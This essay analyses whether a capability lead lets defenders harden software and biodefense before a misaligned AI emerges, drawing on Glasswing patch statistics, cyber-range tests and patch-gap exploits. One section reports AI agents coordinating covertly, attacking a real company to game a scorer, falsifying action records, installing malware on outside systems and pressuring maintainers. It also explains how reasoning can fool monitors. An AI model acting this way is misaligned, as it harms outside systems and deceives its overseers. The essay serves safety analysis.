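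On a single hard task, however, a modest factor can determine whether an attempt succeeds. Kimi K3 was only months behind the leading American models, but they took full control in about half of the Chrome tests and Kimi K3 never did. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular attack will work. It is more useful for a long contest with many tasks of varying difficulty, in which the stronger side wins somewhat more of them.

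### When growth speeds up

If both sides' capabilities grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant. For example, if both double every 4.7 months, a six-month lead is always worth a factor of 2.4. If growth is faster than exponential, the same lead is worth a larger factor over time.

A simple example is an ability of 1/(T − t) at time t, where T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. Real abilities would hit some limit before then, but the formula describes growth that keeps accelerating on the way. A follower that is g months behind has the ability the leader had g months ago, which is 1/(T − t + g). Dividing one by the other gives

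R = (T − t + g) / (T − t) = 1 + g/(T − t).

| Months left until T | Value of a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| 24 | 1.25 |
| 12 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 7 |

Buterin said in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, whoever is slightly ahead pulls away. He thought a sudden jump would be the worst case. Somebody might discover nanotechnology, or a way to get a hundred times as much out of computers, and use it to find all the other improvements before anyone else could.

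Buterin was worried about a single winner, but the arithmetic is the same whoever leads. If aligned systems lead, accelerating growth helps them, and the capability gap between them and a rival six months behind widens every month. A sudden jump in capability could put a late entrant ahead, and accelerating growth would then help it instead.

The formula also assumes that the lag stays at six months while everything else speeds up. Followers may speed up too, since they can use AI in their own research and copy methods more quickly. If the lag were always a quarter of the time left until T, the ratio would stay at 1.25. AISI's shorter lag in 2026, at a time of faster progress, is mild evidence that this can happen. The defenders' lead would then shrink in months without growing in ability, while engineers would still need months to install patches or air filters.

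### The polarity problem

Philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein use the name "polarity problem" for the question of whether the future will have one superintelligence or several. In the simplest model by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, the first powerful AI attacks the second as soon as it can, and the second prepares a defense as soon as it can. Both take equally long to become powerful, so that time cancels out. Let the second AI start L months after the first, and let A and D be the times needed to prepare an attack and a defense. The first AI wins if

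A < L + D.

The defender has to make up for its late start as well as prepare. Suppose someone expects L to be months long, A and D to be days long, and D to be about half of A. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assign probabilities matching this view to the six possible orderings of the three times, and get at least a 92 percent chance that one AI defeats the other.

They were considering a first AI that attacks. If aligned AI comes first, it starts preparing its defense L months before the attacker even exists, and the defense is ready in time if

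D < L + A.

A long lead helps whoever has it, whether they are attacking or defending. Defenders can use the lead time to harden, plus the time an attacker spends preparing, as long as they keep working after it appears. With the same six probabilities, the first AI now succeeds in defending itself at least 98 percent of the time, because defense is the slowest of the three in only two percent of cases.

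That result depends on defense taking only days, which may be realistic for an AI protecting its own computers but not for a country protecting its hospitals. Suppose instead that the lead averages 5.5 months (with a standard deviation of one month), attack averages two months (standard deviation one) and defense averages nine (standard deviation two). If all three are independent and normally distributed, the defense is ready in time in only 27 percent of cases. Cutting the average defense time to six months raises this to 73 percent. These figures are invented, but they show how much a few months can matter when the lead and the defense time are similar.

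The model simplifies a good deal by assuming that an attack succeeds completely unless the defense is complete, that there is only one round, and that the two sides can't make a deal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein later relax some other assumptions, including the limit of two AIs.

They tentatively think several superintelligences would be safer than one. If only one AI in ten is aligned, a single winner has a one-in-ten chance of being aligned, but a large population would include many AIs on humanity's side. They admit that people could become casualties if the AIs fought a long war. The argument is weaker when aligned AI already has a long lead, because a single winner would then most likely be aligned.

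### Leads that the measurements miss

All these lags are measured between public releases, but developers have models before they release them, so the real lead over outsiders is longer. Epoch AI distinguishes an early internal version of Mythos Preview, about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, from the much stronger one that defenders received in April. In AISI's tests, the stronger version finished both of AISI's simulated networks, including one that no model had completed before. But an unreleased model adds to hardening only if somebody uses it for defense, and followers may have unreleased models too. If the leader's internal model is misaligned, its rivals' lag provides no protection.

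Theft can end a lead overnight, since a thief needs only enough chips to run the stolen model. The figures wouldn't show this either, because they are based on public releases and a thief has strong reasons to keep the theft secret.

A developer with a new method is even harder to allow for, because the followers in these comparisons have mostly built the same kind of system as the leaders. Mythos Preview, which was about seven months ahead of trend, gives some idea of how large a jump is possible. That jump is as large as the longest lag AISI measured in 2026. If a careless company four to seven months behind had made that jump instead, it would have caught up with the leaders or moved up to three months ahead.

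## Project Glasswing: what defenders did with early access

A lead over attackers helps defenders only if they use it to fix flaws, and Project Glasswing is the closest real example of defenders trying to do this. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would withhold Claude Mythos Preview from the public. It gave the model to about 50 organizations to find and fix flaws in their own software and in *open-source* software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and many had already been using the model for several weeks. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare.

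Project Glasswing resembles the optimists' plan because defenders had a much better tool than attackers for months. But the optimists imagine aligned AI doing most of the work of securing the world. In Glasswing, people still had to check what the model found, get the repairs made and persuade users to install them.

### From 23,019 findings to 97 patches

Anthropic itself used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Its May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the model had found 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity. People, mostly at six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these serious ones. They confirmed that 90.6 percent were real, but only 62.4 percent were as serious as the model had rated them.

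By then, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to *maintainers*, the people who look after open-source programs, and the maintainers had patched 75 of them. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the totals for flaws of every severity as of the same date. The dashboard Anthropic (2026) maintains has figures for November 2, which also cover other Claude models.

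| Stage | Serious flaws, May | All flaws, May | All flaws, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model finds a possible flaw | 6,202 | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| People check it | 1,752 | – | 6,376 |
| They confirm it is real | 1,587 | – | 6,009 |
| Maintainers receive a report | 530 | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Maintainers patch it | 75 | 97 | 629 |

The top row makes the drop look worse than it is because it includes every distinct crash or suspected flaw the models produced, before anyone reviewed it, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). The May figures were also early, since maintainers normally have 90 days to fix a flaw before the details become public. By November, many of the reports were more than 90 days old, but maintainers had still patched only 12 percent of the flaws reported to them, up from 6 percent in May.

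### Why finding stopped being the bottleneck

Finding a serious flaw used to take a skilled researcher weeks. Mythos Preview made that step much faster, but the later steps still need people. Somebody has to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is, check that it hasn't already been fixed and write a report. The maintainer then has to understand the report, design a change that doesn't break anything else, test it and release it. According to Anthropic, serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, but in May that average could include only the flaws that maintainers had fixed quickly, because slower fixes weren't finished yet.

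Many maintainers are volunteers, and they were already flooded with poor reports written with AI. Several told Anthropic they had no spare capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly so they had time to design patches. That was a reasonable request, because reports that maintainers have no time to read don't make software safer, and sorting through them takes time away from more serious flaws.

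The later figures suggest that patching has hardly sped up. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security vendor VulnCheck who has followed Anthropic's records since the launch, found 421 patched flaws on the dashboard in early September (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). The total rose from 97 in May to 421 and then to 629 in November, or roughly 100 a month throughout. Over the same period, Anthropic's models found about 2,800 new candidate flaws a month.

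At 100 patches a month, maintainers would need more than three and a half years to fix the 4,458 reported flaws still open in November. Some reports are wrong, and some describe flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. But even if only half need a patch, the work would take almost two years, while open-weight models are only four to seven months behind the leading models at hacking.

In October Anthropic tried to remove one of the human steps, checking findings before reporting them. Its new OSS Scanner sends unchecked reports to open-source projects that ask for them. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check findings. Anthropic had already sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to willing maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws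 Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

This gets reports out faster but leaves maintainers with more checking to do. Anthropic's scanner produced 34 reports about curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Of these, 19 were not security flaws, six were minor and nine were still undecided in November. Since late October curl has accepted reports of low- or medium-severity flaws only in public, because so many reports were coming in from all sources, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026). That saves the maintainers work, but attackers can read about those flaws as soon as the maintainers can.

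### Companies with access and companies without

Large companies coped much better. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model. But a company that publicizes its success may not be typical, and Mozilla might have found many of the flaws without Mythos Preview.

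In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London used public records of software flaws to test the effect of access. Mosk compared 13 Glasswing members with 267 Chinese companies, from Huawei to small router makers. The members were the twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself, and IBM, which joined in May. Anthropic's terms bar Chinese companies from all its models, so none of them could join.

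The method is called *difference-in-differences*. Mosk measured the proportional change in each group's monthly disclosures from the six months before the launch to the six months after. He then subtracted the change at the Chinese companies from the change at the members. Anything that raised disclosures by the same percentage in both groups cancels out.

The members' disclosures rose by about 120 percent relative to the Chinese companies'. Members had averaged 29 flaws per company per month, so this amounts to about 36 more. The number of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, rose by a similar amount, so the model wasn't finding only the easy ones.

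The records suggest that the members were finding new flaws rather than publishing a backlog of old reports. The median time between registering a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, and the number each company's own team found rose from about four a month to 32.

Mosk also looked for signs that the extra work was delaying repairs. The members took no longer than before to fix flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, an outside program that records when it tells a company about a flaw and publishes an advisory once the company has shipped a fix. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent. Linux distributions, which package other people's software for users, still shipped fixes for members' flaws in a median of one day.

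This is good evidence that the flaws companies chose to publish didn't overwhelm them. It is weaker evidence about the rest, because both measures cover only flaws that somebody eventually fixed and disclosed. The 13 members together published about 470 extra flaws a month, while Glasswing's roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious ones in the first month. Unfixed flaws could therefore be accumulating without appearing in Mosk's data. Members were also slow before they had access, fixing only 28 percent of the Zero Day Initiative's reports within 90 days.

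### What attackers did

Publishing a flaw can help attackers, because many users are slow to install the fix. Attackers had earlier exploited 1.4 percent of members' flaws within a month of publication. Mosk found that this share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two-thirds, relative to the Chinese companies.

The share of published flaws that attackers exploited fell after the launch, but the number did not. Both before and after, members published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. The share can fall just because companies publish more flaws. If attackers exploit six flaws out of 400, the share is 1.5 percent, and if they exploit six out of 800, it halves even though there are just as many attacks. Mosk calls the decline suggestive rather than established. The counts are large enough to rule out a doubling of attacks but too small to rule out a moderate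 rise or fall.

Publishing so many more flaws caused no visible surge in attacks. Mosk attributes this to attackers having limited capacity and choosing the flaws that benefit them most. In *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, Todd reports a similar pattern for AI-discovered flaws in general. Attackers exploited 14 of 1,061 in the first half of 2026, about the same rate as for other flaws.

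A late misaligned AI might not behave like these attackers. If it could run many copies of itself, it could try thousands of published flaws that criminals had ignored because they had easier ways to make money. For most of the study period, attackers also had nothing as capable as Mythos Preview, and before the launch they had probably already prepared many of the attacks seen in those months. The study is therefore much more informative about what defenders can do during a lead than about what happens when it ends.

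### How far to trust the comparison

Mosk assumes that disclosures would have grown by the same percentage in both groups without Glasswing. The two groups did follow roughly similar paths in the months before access, and he found no effect when he reran the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier. But the groups are very different. Even the 27 larger Chinese technology companies in the sample published only about five flaws a month each before the launch.

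Another possible problem is that Chinese law requires companies to report flaws to the government within two days and restricts what they can tell foreigners. If the government had tightened these rules in April, Chinese disclosures would have fallen and Glasswing would have looked more effective than it was. Mosk found no sign of this. Chinese companies published more flaws in their own products after the launch, and outside researchers received credit for more of them.

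The effect of Mythos Preview is harder to separate from that of other American AI, because the Chinese companies couldn't use Anthropic's public models either. When Mosk allows for a separate jump in February, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview falls from about 120 percent to about 63 percent. He also compared the members with 26 large companies outside China that weren't launch partners. That effect is about 40 percent and statistically weaker, and the comparison ends in May because some of those companies may have gained access in June.

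Both checks may understate the effect. They count March as a month without access, although many partners were already using the model, and two months is a short time to find, fix and publish a flaw. An increase of at least 40 percent seems likely, and 120 percent is probably too high for Mythos Preview alone. Either figure supports the optimists' claim that better AI helps defenders find more flaws. But Anthropic chose some of the world's largest technology companies as partners, and they have security teams that most hospitals and water companies cannot afford.

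### Why VulnCheck counted so few repairs

A week after the November dashboard update, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gave a much gloomier account. It uses Anthropic's *disclosure ledger*, a public list of flaws the company has reported or plans to report, with most details hidden until maintainers have had time to respond. Of 37,966 findings, the ledger listed 7,349 and marked 217 as fixed, only 15 more than in September. Garrity, who wrote the analysis, called this a staggering failure.

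Both accounts can be right because they cover different software. Mosk studied companies' own products. The ledger covers only the open-source flaws that Anthropic handles, so a flaw that Microsoft or Cisco finds and fixes in its own code never appears there. A company can also tell its paid staff to fix a flaw this week, which nobody can do with volunteer maintainers. Anthropic made the same point in May about customers who used one of its public models on their own code. Those customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, while open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported.

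The ledger also undercounts repairs. On the day it showed 217 fixes, Anthropic's dashboard showed 629. KIberblick explains that the larger number includes every flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, whether or not the maintainer answered the report. In September, the ledger showed 202 fixes and the dashboard 421. In June, VulnCheck had noticed that the ledger showed 27 fixes although Anthropic reported 88 published advisories. By the dashboard's count, maintainers patched 208 flaws between September and November, compared with 15 by the ledger's.

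Some of VulnCheck's other criticisms are weaker than they look. Anthropic defines the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as flaws that its own models found more than once, but VulnCheck treats them as a sign that other people found the flaws first while Anthropic delayed. VulnCheck also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells data on software flaws, just as Anthropic has an interest in the success of its own program.

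Even the larger count of 629 open-source patches is small compared with the 5,087 reports. Garrity's September analysis also shows that the models overrate the severity of flaws. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 percent. If nearly every report is marked urgent, maintainers have to work out for themselves what to fix first.

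Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that a flaw is harmless once the defender finds it. That was fairly close to true for the companies in Mosk's study, at least for the flaws they published, but not for most open-source projects. For those projects, a model that finds flaws ten times as fast mainly produces a longer list of known flaws, which could itself be dangerous if someone stole it before the maintainers had fixed them.

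### Who was left out

Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but about 200 organizations had access. Chinese and Russian companies did not have access, and neither did the independent researchers who search other people's software for flaws and rely partly on the rewards for income.

Excluding Chinese companies leaves a security gap in other countries too. Attackers who exploit flaws in Chinese products mostly target routers and cameras, which they hijack in large numbers and link into networks that can hide where an attack comes from. Anthropic might reasonably worry that a model given to a Chinese company would end up with Chinese government hackers, but a misaligned AI could take over an insecure router regardless of who made it or where its owner lived.

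Some of the benefit reached outsiders indirectly. After the launch, a researcher who had previously worked only on members' software reported 57 percent fewer flaws in that software than one who had never worked on it, and about two and a half times as many in the software of other companies outside China. Mosk thinks these researchers moved to code where they didn't have to compete with Mythos Preview. But the absolute numbers are small. Even researchers who had worked mostly on members' software reported only about one fewer flaw in it every two years.

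In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with another of its programs and opened the combined program to many more defenders, including regional hospitals, town utilities and open-source maintainers. If Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview, attackers could download a similar model before many small organizations could apply for the defenders' tool.

Todd also reports newer results, in which the partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, more than 33,000 of them serious. These figures come from a survey of only some partners, and fewer than half of those said how many flaws they had patched. The number of flaws found is impressive, but outsiders can't tell how much the work improved security.

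### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI launched a similar program, Daybreak, on May 11 (Jungco, 2026, *OpenAI’s Daybreak Uses Codex Security to Hunt Software Vulnerabilities*), and soon reached the same conclusion about the bottleneck. In June, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) described a shift from finding flaws to automating repairs, including patches that the company's models wrote for critical flaws in browsers and operating systems. The company restricted its specialized model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to verified defenders.

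By August OpenAI had a newer version of that model, and OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) warned that defenders had less and less time to prepare. The next month, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and technical support. OpenAI plans to spend it over six months on groups that Glasswing mostly missed at first, such as local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. How many flaws those groups fix will depend on whether they have staff to use the help.

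Glasswing began with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Many partners now use Mythos Preview to write patches, so the credits can pay for repairs as well as searches, but they don't pay volunteers to review the patches. Direct support for maintainers has been much smaller. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others gave $12.5 million in grants in March to help maintainers sort incoming reports and fix the bugs.

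Automated repair could greatly shorten the slowest stage of the open-source work. Maintainers would still have to review each patch unless they trusted an AI to test and release patches by itself. That would be safe only if the AI were aligned, because a misaligned one could add new flaws to thousands of programs while appearing to fix old ones.

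## Tests of newer models against hardened software

A late entrant might have a better model than the defenders had when they repaired their software, so the repairs have to hold against models that did not exist at the time. In 2026, testers ran successive models against the same simulated networks, which gives some direct evidence of how long a defense lasts.

### From a weak network to a hardened one

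Before April 2026, no publicly released model had finished "The Last Ones", AISI's simulation of a small company with weak defenses. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. In later tests, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten attempts and also finished a simulation of an industrial control system in three of ten. AISI had warned in April that it could not say how the model would do against a well-defended network.

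AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI had deliberately left a way into its earlier ranges but left none in Zero Energy, so a model had to find an opening that the builders did not know about.

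AISI announced on December 1 that two models had solved Zero Energy (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| OpenAI model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
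| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the network went from stopping every attempt to stopping none in about four months. That is about as long as the shortest lag AISI has measured between closed and open-weight models. The change may have been less abrupt than the table suggests, because GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer.

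Twelve successes in twelve attempts are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably beat this network, but weak evidence about how many other hardened networks it could beat, since all twelve attempts were on the same one. Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra and concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the abilities it saw did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two testers probably mean slightly different things by "hardened".

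### What the conditions leave open

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several conditions that made the test easier, including that AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. This matters a lot for predicting what the public could do with the released model, but very little for predicting what a late entrant could do, because its developer may never have added safeguards.

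A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an intruder would be after gaining a foothold. The result is better evidence about what a model can do inside a network than about whether it can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two separately. Experts had designed this network to be secure, so the error is also a small piece of evidence that such networks can still be misconfigured.

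The test's biggest gap is that Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no team watching for intruders or responding to them. Irregular's results suggest that such a team could still help a lot. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on the firm's tests of finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it scored 52 percent on evasion, compared with Sol's 51. If models are getting better at breaking in faster than at hiding, detection may keep working longer than other defenses. The NCSC thinks that defenders could probably detect attacks like those in the test, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. They would still have to respond quickly, because GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

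The models had no internet access, and the network had no cloud systems or real users, which gave them fewer ways in. But the network was also smaller than most company networks, so they had less to work through. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". The NCSC warns against treating these findings as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, although it thinks the latest models could probably compromise some British company networks.

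The low cost of an attempt helps both attackers and defenders. At $168 an attempt, an attacker could try a thousand similar networks for $168,000, and even if only two percent of the attacks succeeded, each success would cost $8,400. A company could also pay $168 to test whether its own network could be breached and then repair it, but this works only if the company gets the model first and can make the repair in time. The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach a comparable level during 2027.

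It advises patching internet-connected systems within hours instead of days, and disconnecting those that nobody can patch or monitor. Disconnecting is the more durable defense because it does not depend on finding every flaw before a stronger model does.

### When a fix gives away the flaw

Publishing a fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can try to exploit it until the fix reaches users' machines. This period is called the *patch gap*. Exploiting it used to take so much skill and effort that few attackers could do it, but the problem gets worse as attackers' models improve.

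In October 2026, Epoch AI gave Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out (Ament, Edelman and Barry 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The model produced a working attack on each of the six versions released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours and cost about $1,000. No provider's safeguards stopped the attempts.

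The $1,000 excludes preparation, and the researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including building a realistic test environment. They spent about as much on Google's Chrome browser without success, though they do not consider that strong evidence that a better model would fail. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also needed a second flaw that was not public. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27, so repeating the attacks should now be harder.

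Both browsers now release updates every week, but that may be too slow. Suppose fixes become public at random times, reach users in the next release and protect everyone as soon as it comes out. An attacker who starts work when a fix becomes public can then exploit any flaw whose fix waits longer for release than the attack takes to build.

| Time between releases | Fixes exposed if an attack takes 48 hours | If it takes 12 hours |
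|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | 93% | 98% |
| One week | 71% | 93% |
| One day | None | 50% |

Moving from monthly to weekly releases barely helps against an attacker who needs only 12 hours. Users also take time to install updates, so every figure is worse in practice. A hospital that takes nine months to install a patch may be safer while nobody knows about the flaw than during the nine months after the patch comes out.

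This makes a large repair campaign risky while it is under way. Programs like Project Glasswing produce thousands of fixes, and each one protects people who install it promptly but helps attackers target those who don't. A late entrant that appeared during the campaign could use the published fixes to look for machines without them. Those openings close only when the patches are installed, so if the defenders' lead ended a month too early, some of the world could be worse off than if they had never started.

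Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and shortening the wait before release. Volunteers who develop software in public would find it hard to keep fixes private. Secrecy may not last long for commercial software either, since AI is getting better at working out what changed in a program without its source code.

So far the damage has been limited. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, with no comparable rise in attacks. By November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed them partly to cheap, capable open models, but the attackers used only known weaknesses. The release of GLM-5.3 in August fits this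 timing but doesn't prove that the model caused the rise.

### Finding and repairing together

Defenders could shorten the dangerous period if the same system that finds a flaw also repairs it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that ended in August 2025. Seven teams built systems that had to work without human help on widely used open-source programs. The organizers had planted flaws in the programs, and the systems earned points for finding the flaws and for patching them without breaking anything else.

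In the final, the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43 of them, or 80 percent. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and wrote patches for 11. Each task cost about $152 on average. Those systems used models more than a year older than GPT-6.2 Astra, so systems using today's models could probably do better.

By comparison, as of November 2026 maintainers had patched 12 percent of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Automatic tests judged the competition systems' patches, which did not depend on busy maintainers to review them or organizations such as hospitals to install them, so the difference doesn't show that those systems are better than Mythos Preview.

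An organization that repairs its own systems also has fewer people to persuade. AISI spent two weeks using several leading models to search a test copy of its research platform for configuration mistakes. Its staff found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Two weeks is much shorter than any of the measured leads, but the work required engineering, security and AI specialists, and few organizations have all three.

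### What a proof can protect

Searching for flaws can never show that none are left, and a later model may find the ones that remain. In *formal verification*, by contrast, people write a precise specification of what a program should do, then prove mathematically that the code follows it for every possible input, and a computer checks the proof. If the specification rules out a certain kind of failure, no attacker, however capable, can cause that failure through the verified code as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

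The optimists most need this kind of defense against a late entrant that surpasses earlier systems. The best-known example is seL4, a small *kernel* (the central program that controls what other programs on a computer can do), which researchers in Australia verified in 2009. DARPA later used it in an unmanned helicopter. Professional hackers had full control of a part of the helicopter's computer that wasn't needed for flying, but they could not break into the rest.

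Little software is verified because verification takes so much work. The original seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C code, and verifying it took roughly 20 person-years, or one person-year for about 435 lines. At that rate, verifying a system with 30 million lines would take nearly 70,000 person-years. If AI reduced the work by a factor of a thousand, it would take about 70 person-years, which a large company could easily afford. But large programs are usually harder to verify per line than small ones, and many have no agreed description of what they should do.

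The protection also depends on the proof's assumptions being true. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington found 16 bugs in three verified systems for coordinating many computers. None contradicted the proofs about the systems' core methods. Most were at the boundary between verified and unverified code, where an assumption was false. A year later, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in common processors that could leak secrets from correct programs because the hardware did not behave as programmers had assumed.

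A specification can also be wrong. If it allows a nurse to override a drug pump and an attacker has the nurse's password, verified software will carry out the attacker's order. In most cases where AI models entered real systems during tests in summer 2026, they used basic means such as exposed passwords, Martin reported in September. Verification would therefore be most useful for a few critical components, such as kernels, encryption software and the controls that separate parts of a network. A late entrant could still attack people, passwords and settings.

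### Can the first systems be trusted with defense?

Those tests in summer 2026 are also relevant to the first premise of the optimistic case, that early systems will be aligned enough to do the defending. In July, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, when some of the models attacked Hugging Face, a real company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the incident.

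*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another set up a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many had impossible tasks and wanted to trick the scorer into passing them.

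The agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for others. In the investigators' data, at least 20 percent of the agents showed clear interest in altering the records of their actions, and about 7 percent of the records contained small falsifications. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to fool the scorer, not people.

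Hundreds of the ExploitGym agents cooperated against the interests of their developer without being instructed to cooperate, which is a poor result for a plan in which many copies of an AI check one another's work. The investigation covered only about a week of activity, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, although the investigators said they had disclosed any other removals important to their conclusions. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

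The Claude incidents were smaller. Anthropic found four cases in which its models entered real outside systems during hacking tests, each time without working with other agents or hiding what they did. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded instead that the models had reasoned in a biased way toward that belief and acted recklessly.

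In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more risk of real harm but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company and assumed, without checking, that it had permission to attack. It attacked much less often in reruns that suggested it lacked permission.

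The models pursued their tasks, or a passing score on them, in ways their developers did not want. Neither company found an AI trying to gain power for itself, but by the definition used here the models were still misaligned in those episodes. An AI that ignores limits to get a high score could do a lot of damage while defending a hospital.

Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is asking Claude to carry out a cyberattack. This is less reassuring for defenders, who routinely test networks by having AI attack them, often with the usual safeguards off and other people's systems within reach. CyberScoop reported that in AISI tests that intentionally allowed internet access, a model tried to pressure outside software maintainers into approving its changes. AISI stressed that the model had not escaped from its test environment.

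Repairing other people's software requires even more trust. In later AISI simulations, GPT-6 Astra invented false identities and submitted malicious code to imitation open-source projects. It carried out such attacks in 29.2 percent of runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). No real project was involved, but real projects of this kind need AI to write most of their patches.

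Newer models show signs of improvement. In Anthropic's simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such an action only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the figures may not predict their behavior on real systems.

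Monitoring could make a less trustworthy model useful sooner. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behavior in these incidents. Another set of monitors, which review a model's reasoning afterward, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning convinced them that nothing was real. Defenders would do better to check what an AI has done than to rely on its explanation.

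Some jobs also require less trust in a model than others. A model that searches for flaws in an isolated copy of a program can do little harm if a person reads its report. Letting a model patch software without review would speed up work like Glasswing's the most, but it requires far more trust.

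## Biodefense: what trials show and how fast protection is installed

Anyone can copy a finished software patch for almost nothing, but factories have to make each air filter or dose of vaccine, and somebody has to deliver it and persuade a person to use it. This has to happen for about eight billion people, so biology is the hardest case for the view that aligned AI could secure the world during a lead of a few months.

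Attacking may also be much cheaper than defending. The United States once bought enough vaccine against a single disease to cover its whole population. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads biosecurity grantmaking at the funder Coefficient Giving, roughly estimated in an interview with 80,000 Hours that this cost at least a thousand times as much as an attack might.

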